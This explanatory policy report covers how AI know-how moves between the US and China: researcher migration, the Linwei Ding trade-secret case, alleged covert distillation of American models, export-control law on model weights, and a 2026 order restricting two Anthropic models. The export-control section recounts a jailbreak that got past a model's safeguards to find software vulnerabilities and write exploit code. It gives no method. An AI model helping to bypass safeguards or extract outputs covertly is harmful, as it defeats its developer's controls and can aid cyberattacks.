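Recruitment is a bigger worry than retention. At NeurIPS 2022, researchers from China made up nearly half of the sampled authors, up from 29 per cent three years earlier. The share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more talented Chinese researchers are staying at home, but they admit the data are limited. American institutions were still hiring from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers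 in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute figure that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, compared with 27 per cent in the 2019 sample. Neither study can show how far visa rules or fear of investigation influenced the people who never came.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 American computer science professors of Chinese descent and found that about half had seven years' experience or less. The paper treats this as a sign that tensions have driven out older professors, but growth alone could explain it. The total had been rising by about 10 per cent a year, fast enough to nearly double in seven years, so about half the professors would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

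### What did it protect?

Publication data can show the costs of the scrutiny much better than its benefits. If the prosecutions deter an engineer from copying a design, researchers have no event to count. Defenders of the scrutiny are right that this biases the public evidence against it.

The fall in collaboration protects the United States only if the lost projects were giving away something harmful. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that joint American and Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, and its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* concluded that policies to protect research "are having an effect". The policies probably did reduce contact, but other researchers count the same kind of decline as a cost.

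Some of the lost collaborations may have posed a security risk. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, the working-paper version of the study by Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), cites research by Stoff and Tiffert that found American institutions publishing with Chinese partners affiliated with the military. None of the productivity studies separates lost papers with military laboratories from lost papers on subjects such as heart disease. Beijing's priorities may also have changed. China's plan for 2016–20 had a dedicated programme for international scientific cooperation, but its two plans since then have had no separate section on the subject, according to the Quincy Institute, which cautions against reading too much into the omission.

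Crime figures can't show whether the programme deterred theft, because a fall in detected thefts may mean that thieves gave up or that they got better at hiding. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to estimate how many thefts would have happened without the programme, but they have no group of American laboratories outside it for comparison. Spies who avoid a university may also hack a company or recruit someone in Germany instead. The intelligence agencies may know more, but they rarely publish it.

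NIH could still have measured part of the effect by checking a random sample of grant holders every year, instead of only those who came under suspicion. It could then have seen whether fewer were hiding foreign posts, and tested Andrew Lelling's claim that frightened researchers now disclose their partners.

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw "scant evidence" that the illegal activity uncovered was worth the heartache and expense (*The China Initiative must end*, 2022). That lack of evidence reveals almost nothing about deterrence, which would leave no evidence even if it worked well. It is more informative about theft from university laboratories, because the Justice Department wanted successes to announce. The department won its first four academic convictions without showing that anyone had stolen a trade secret, which is fairly good evidence that provable theft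 from universities was rare. This does not weaken the cases in industry, where juries did convict people of stealing valuable secrets.

The defenders' best argument is that if fear of prosecution stopped even one theft as costly as Jeff Sessions said the Micron theft was, that could outweigh a great many lost citations. The CSIS think tank accepts that limiting China's access to research may be desirable for security whatever the wider effects, though it urges policymakers to consider the damage at home. But secrets as valuable as Micron's mostly belong to companies, so the argument supports protecting a chip maker's designs much more strongly than investigating a biologist who will publish her results anyway.

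Driving scientists away can also transfer know-how to China more effectively than a joint paper does. In a 2026 working paper (summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*), Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou studied Chinese scientists who returned from abroad, more than half of them from the United States. They found that a local scientist's citation-based quality score rose by about 8 per cent in the year of a first joint paper with a returnee, and that the gain was about 15 per cent three years later. They compared scientists who already had foreign co-authors, to separate the returnee's contribution from the general benefits of working internationally.

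Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that returning researchers take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. Export licences don't cover such knowledge, and prosecutors can't recover it. It is uncertain how much of this knowledge went to China because of the scrutiny, since the returnee figures don't record why people went home, and many would have gone without pressure from Washington.

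## By what routes has AI know-how reached China?

A country can gain four kinds of AI know-how from a rival. Published ideas are methods and results that anyone can read. Unpublished training methods are details that companies keep to themselves, such as how they choose data and which experiments failed. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. Tacit knowledge is largely the ability to run big training jobs, in which engineers must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and spot problems early.

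What reaches China depends on the route:

| Route | Published ideas | Unpublished training methods | Model weights | Tacit skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | No theft needed | Yes, if written down | Yes, if the thief has access | Very little |
| Distillation | No | Only what the answers reveal | No, though it copies some abilities | No |
| People who move | Yes | What they remember | No, unless they steal them | Yes |
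| Open papers and models | Yes | Only once someone publishes them | Yes, if the developer releases them | Very little |

### Theft by an insider: Linwei Ding

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case concerned this infrastructure, not the weights of a Google model.

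While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan. The company wrote of Google's platform in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he promoted Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

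Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of all 14, and a senior FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

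Prosecutors had offered some evidence linking Ding to the state. He had applied for a talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards, and they said he meant to assist two state-controlled entities. But he applied in late 2023, months after the copying. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for part of the offence.

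On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Chhabria described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient.

The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, which MiraclePlus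 denies (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

It is unclear whether China gained anything from the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them" (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). A defence lawyer has an interest in saying that, but prosecutors proved the theft without showing that anyone had built a working system from the files. Ding's legal team also told the court that Zhisuan is defunct. Stolen plans may be hard to use, because a company would still need suitable chips and engineers who could run a system of that size.

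### Distillation: what American companies allege

In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own model on the answers. AI companies use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* points out. But the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

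The public dispute began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model nearly matched leading American systems in January 2025 at a much lower reported cost. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In February 2026 OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models (Eadicicco 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*).

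Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more in about six weeks (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

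These figures can't be added together because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. They also don't measure how much a Chinese model learned, since an exchange may be a trivial question or a long piece of code. Some of the increase could come from better detection.

On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained this way. The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction.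 In Ding's case, even a weaker link to the state failed in court.

### What China answered and what outsiders could check

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. The ministry did not address the claims about particular companies (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation explained its Kimi K3 model's performance, which it credited to changes in its architecture.

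The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge that companies took the output covertly and against the provider's terms. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials conceded a little more in private, telling American officials at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment.

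Outsiders can confirm that Chinese researchers distil American models, but they can't check the scale because the American companies hold the usage records. Those companies also compete with the firms they accuse. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to produce training material in other languages. The papers show that researchers openly distil models on a modest scale, but they neither prove nor refute Anthropic's account of covert campaigns thousands of times larger.

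A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Z.AI missed its November 2026 target for its next flagship model, partly because stronger American defences had made distillation harder, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If these accounts are right, both companies relied on distillation more than Beijing's replies suggest. But Z.AI still released an improved version of an existing model that month, so it could make some progress without the flagship.

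Distillation probably helps most at the later stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking it affects post-training, in which developers refine how a model performs particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the basic abilities, depends more on computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled abilities may not last as American companies get better at stopping the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument is hard to reconcile with the agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work, unless that work is also very easy to stop.

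### Where the engineers trained

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the roughly 200 researchers behind five DeepSeek papers and reported in 2025 that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that nobody who worked on the company's V2 model had returned from overseas.

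For the other companies, the public evidence is mostly about their founders, whose backgrounds vary. Yan Junjie of MiniMax earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jiang Daxin of StepFun worked for Microsoft in China, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot trained in America. These few cases show that an American degree is not essential, but they are not enough to establish how the companies' wider workforces were trained.

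Where a researcher has worked probably matters more than where they studied. A student who spends a year in an American university laboratory learns to design experiments and judge results, but few universities have enough chips for the largest training jobs. An engineer from Google or OpenAI may have run one, and so carries the know-how that is hardest to steal or distil and can pass it on without taking any files. Chinese companies also gain this skill by training their own large models. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were in America in 2019 have stayed there.

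### Papers and open models, in both directions

Open publication has probably carried more basic ideas than the other routes, and Americans have gained from it too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and developers in China and elsewhere adopted it. The transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that make very deep networks easier to train. A team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had popularized these shortcuts in 2015.

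Weights also cross borders legally, without spies or student exchanges, when a company releases them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on one. This is a real security drawback of open models, though a small chatbot built on an older Llama model does not prove a significant military gain.

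DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper on its training method, and within weeks researchers at Berkeley had reproduced part of the method's effect in much smaller models. DeepSeek also released versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. Americans could therefore download an American model improved with the output of a Chinese one. Sacks suspected that the Chinese model had itself learned from OpenAI. The New Indian Express reports that the San Francisco start-up behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, later acknowledged building a product on a Chinese open model.

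### How much passes through universities?

University exchange arguably now accounts for little of this flow. Ding took his files from a company, 12 years after coming to America as a student. Anyone with access to a commercial model can attempt distillation, and the researchers in Shanghai didn't need an American colleague to do it. Papers and open models are available online. The most valuable unpublished methods and weights belong to companies, and most of their staff never share them with a visiting student. Legal controls on weights and access therefore address these losses more directly than visa refusals do.

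On the other view, universities teach the skills people need to use know-how that arrives by other routes. A stolen design or a set of model answers is of little use to people who don't understand it. Ding's master's degree also helped him get the jobs that led to Google. Counting DeepSeek's staff may understate American influence, since researchers who never left China may have learned from professors who did. This is plausible because the research on returning scientists found that their new co-authors improved.

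The skills argument is convincing as an account of how China's AI industry grew, but much less so as a prediction of what new limits on students would achieve. China already has the teachers, and more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad. Judging what China would lose if the exchange stopped requires knowing how much the other researchers improved because of their time in America, which nobody seems to have measured.

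## When does sharing AI know-how count as an export?

American controls on AI models have so far relied on export law, which officials wrote mostly for machines, blueprints and software that one person hands to another. The main rules for know-how with both civil and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS used them in October 2022 to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and has since tried to extend them to model weights and to the remote use of models and chips.

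### What "technology" and "release" mean

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. It can be a file, a drawing or a conversation. This definition fits instructions for making a jet-engine blade well. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which may help with thousands of items without being necessary for any one of them.

Sending technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Wuhan who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, wherever they were born.

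A deemed export requires an actual release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that nobody has revealed. Handing over source code, the version of a program people can read, counts as a deemed export, but handing over object code, the version a computer runs, does not.

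Even a real release often needs no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and whether a licence is needed depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If no specific entry covers the information, an American can usually send it to an ordinary civilian recipient in China without a licence.

### Published information and fundamental research

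The regulations don't cover published information, whoever receives it. They also exempt a manuscript that an American sends to a foreign co-author or a journal, as long as the aim is to publish it if the journal accepts it. A separate exemption for fundamental research, which follows NSDD-189, covers unpublished results that the researchers intend and are free to publish. It doesn't cover material the researchers were given to work with, so if a company gives a university controlled design data for a project, the data stay controlled.

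As a result, a scientist may need a licence to email an unpublished method to a colleague in Harbin but not to post it on a public website. Controlling publicly available information would achieve little, and Harvard Law Review links the exemption to the constitutional protection of free access to information. But the rule favours publication even when a small, private exchange would be safer.

The exemption also doesn't change grant conditions. A joint paper with Nanjing University may be exempt from export controls and still violate the NSF's planned ban on projects with restricted institutions.

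### Two lists with different consequences

For most Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the export regulations. Published papers are not subject to the regulations, so an American may send one to Beihang University, discuss it and write another open paper with a colleague there.

The Treasury's SDN list is much stricter. Americans generally may not pay, trade with or provide services to anyone on it, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. The statute behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", but only those that already exist, so it is less clear whether an American may edit or help to write something new with a sanctioned organisation. The difference between the lists became important in a 2026 dispute over submissions to the NeurIPS conference, which the next section covers.

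A partner's ownership can matter too. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the extension that November, after President Trump's trade talks with Xi Jinping, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Unless BIS renewed the suspension, Americans must again check who owns a Chinese partner, as well as whether the partner itself is listed.

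### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt to control AI models themselves a week before it left office. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A company would need a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. By default, BIS would refuse licences for most destinations outside a group of close allies.

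The control applied wherever the developer was, and it covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to US controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would need an American licence to pass its own model to another company in China. BIS probably could not have enforced that requirement.

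The rule exempted open-weight models, and their release also raised the threshold for controlling closed ones. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less computing power than the largest open model. A company could also train an open model further in private without the result being covered, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. These exemptions made sense because requiring a licence for a weaker model would protect nothing if a rival could download a stronger one. But each larger open release, including a Chinese one, would narrow the scope of the American control. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the conditions.

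Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced the rule's "rescission". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes the announcement as a press release in which the department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091 from the control list. Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat the rule as repealed from the May 2025 announcement.

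### The directive of 12 June 2026

Between those two dates, the Commerce Department imposed export controls by letter on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

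At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) quotes the requirement and says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

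Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. National Law Review (2026) called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The reason Lutnick gave was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had used a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

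Anthropic said from the start that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

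*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the dispute ended, reports the company's own tests. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If the tests are accurate, the Amazon technique gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, though it says testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

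A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the vulnerabilities had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Worry about foreign access was also reasonable. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and a foreign intelligence service would want it. That is a good argument for guarding Mythos 5 closely, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user of Fable 5 within hours, because the known bypass had not unlocked those abilities.

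A nationality rule was also a poor way to stop the users Lutnick named. It barred a Canadian employee of an American law firm, but an intelligence service could get around it by using an American front. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation had allegedly reached Claude covertly.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS privately inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered all foreign nationals, although the regulation names only certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found a factual basis for the risk in the public record, but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement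 on that ground.

The other power, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked whether the department had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they read the act as requiring.

Both powers also apply only if there is an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have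 that power.

Commerce could answer that access gives away part of the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. This comparison doesn't settle the policy question, because distillation may be cheap and happen on a huge scale. But a court would have to apply the regulations as BIS wrote them, and they require a release.

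The essay also mentions an exemption for widely disseminated software, which creates a dilemma for Commerce. If using a hosted model counts as receiving it, Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 was already widely disseminated and therefore exempt. If it doesn't count, there was no release to control.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a single answer from a model can be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. Step-by-step instructions for a weapons component could well qualify. But the letter applied to the models as a whole, so it also covered answers with no such information, such as help with a job application.

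Commerce had a stronger argument when it came to Anthropic's own foreign staff, at least those who worked directly with the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and a release to a foreign employee in San Francisco is the standard example of a deemed export.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive annulled. A week later Commerce withdrew the letter, so the court may never have to decide whether the directive was lawful.

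### How access came back

The restrictions ended in two steps. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its small group of users by name. The same day, OpenAI released its newest model to a small group of partners at the government's request, but it received no comparable order.

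According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown led the talks with Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Lutnick wrote in his letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing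 power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this had begun before the dispute, and more government testing could make releases safer. But Anthropic made the promises while it could not sell its best model, and no published rule specifies what would be enough from the next developer.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Now that the directive has been withdrawn and 4E091 is gone, no standing rule seems to apply specifically to the weights of advanced AI models, but the general rules still cover them. An American company needs a licence to send closed weights to an organisation on the Entity List, or to anyone if it knows that the weights will reach Chinese military intelligence. BIS can also send another letter to any developer without warning. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category for newly controlled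 items, which would at least give companies advance notice of a rule.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect arrangements, such as a data centre whose Singaporean customer trains models for a Chinese company.

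BIS regulates the supply of chips here, so its legal position is better than it was in June. But a data centre that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers, and that requirement comes close to regulating a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS previously advised that providing computing power is not an export, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

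### Four things a laboratory might share

Suppose an American AI laboratory wants to work on safety with a research group at a Chinese university. It could share a published paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the unpublished code behind its next paper, a private test of whether a model has dangerous abilities, or the weights of a closed model.

| What the laboratory shares | Exempt as published or fundamental research? | Licence if the university is on no list? | Licence if it is on the Entity List? |
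|---|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability paper | Yes | No | No |
| Unpublished code | If the laboratory is free to publish it and intends to | Usually not | Yes, unless exempt |
| Private dangerous-capability test | Rarely | Depends on the contents | Yes, unless exempt |
| Closed model weights | No | Apparently not, unless BIS has sent a letter | Yes |

The authors may share the paper with their Chinese colleagues and explain it to them. They should be more careful about discussing techniques they left out of the paper because the company wants to keep them secret.

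The fundamental research exemption probably already covers the code if the laboratory will release it with its next paper, but not if the company intends to keep it. Even without the exemption, the company could send ordinary analysis software to an unlisted university, because such software is unlikely to have its own entry on the control list. That wouldn't hold for code for designing advanced chips. A company that wanted to work with a listed university could publish the code first, which would remove the need for a licence but also make the code available to everyone else.

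The private test is the most awkward of the four. A test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may contain answers that nobody should post online, and a published test soon loses its value because developers may train on it. The laboratory therefore has good safety reasons to keep the test secret, but it loses the research exemption by doing so. The control list already has entries on technology for producing certain pathogens and for developing some kinds of hacking tools. The laboratory may need a licence to share an answer key containing such information, even with an unlisted partner, but probably doesn't need one if the questions come from textbooks. It could avoid most of the problem by publishing only the method and its model's scores.

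Closed weights are the most valuable of the four items, yet the law on them is surprisingly loose. A company could apparently send them to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, although no sensible company would do so without asking BIS first, and BIS could forbid the transfer by letter the same day. If the company publishes the weights, export law largely stops applying to them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at other points in the supply chain. A future government might want to require a licence for publication, but Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment.

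The answers are largely the same if the Chinese partner sends a visiting researcher to California, because releasing the code or weights to her there would be a deemed export to China. If the partner were on the SDN list, the laboratory could safely share little beyond the published paper.

The Chinese group would also have to check its own country's law before it sent anything back. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its catalogue of restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Exporters had to begin registering transfers of all 40 immediately, while the ministry was still collecting comments. The registration rule covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it to a foreigner,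 putting it under foreign control and anything else the ministry later specifies. Beijing, like Washington, has thus had difficulty deciding what counts as exporting an AI model.

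## How do espionage fears constrain AI safety collaboration?

American and Chinese scientists publish AI safety research together, and American export law mostly does not restrict published work. Joint papers are also the easiest part of the exchange to count. Private conversations, shared test results and projects that scientists were afraid to start are rarely recorded, so publication counts are a better measure of the collaboration that continued under scrutiny than of the collaboration that scrutiny prevented.

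### How much joint research exists

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. China was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data, so it kept that position throughout the China Initiative. But most American safety research had no foreign co-authors.

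Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of nations, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Safety is a small part of that work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* found that, among the most-cited tenth of safety papers from each year, 58 per cent had American authors, 20 per cent had Chinese authors and 15 per cent had European authors. China ranked second for safety papers overall, but its authors were less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. The observatory's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found the same.

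Both counts cover only papers with an English title or abstract, so they miss some Chinese work. Even so, an American looking for a partner probably has fewer Chinese safety researchers to choose from than the size of China's AI industry suggests, which would limit joint work even without espionage fears.

Joint US–China work has become a smaller share of AI research. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (about 3 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. Neither figure separates out safety research, and there seems to be no good count of joint safety papers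 after 2022.

### Dialogues and safety institutes

Scientists also meet in Track II dialogues, talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. The best-known series on this subject, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao. They met in Oxfordshire, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025. In Beijing, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice, they suggested joint research on verification mechanisms, which are technical ways to check claims about an AI system or its computing hardware.

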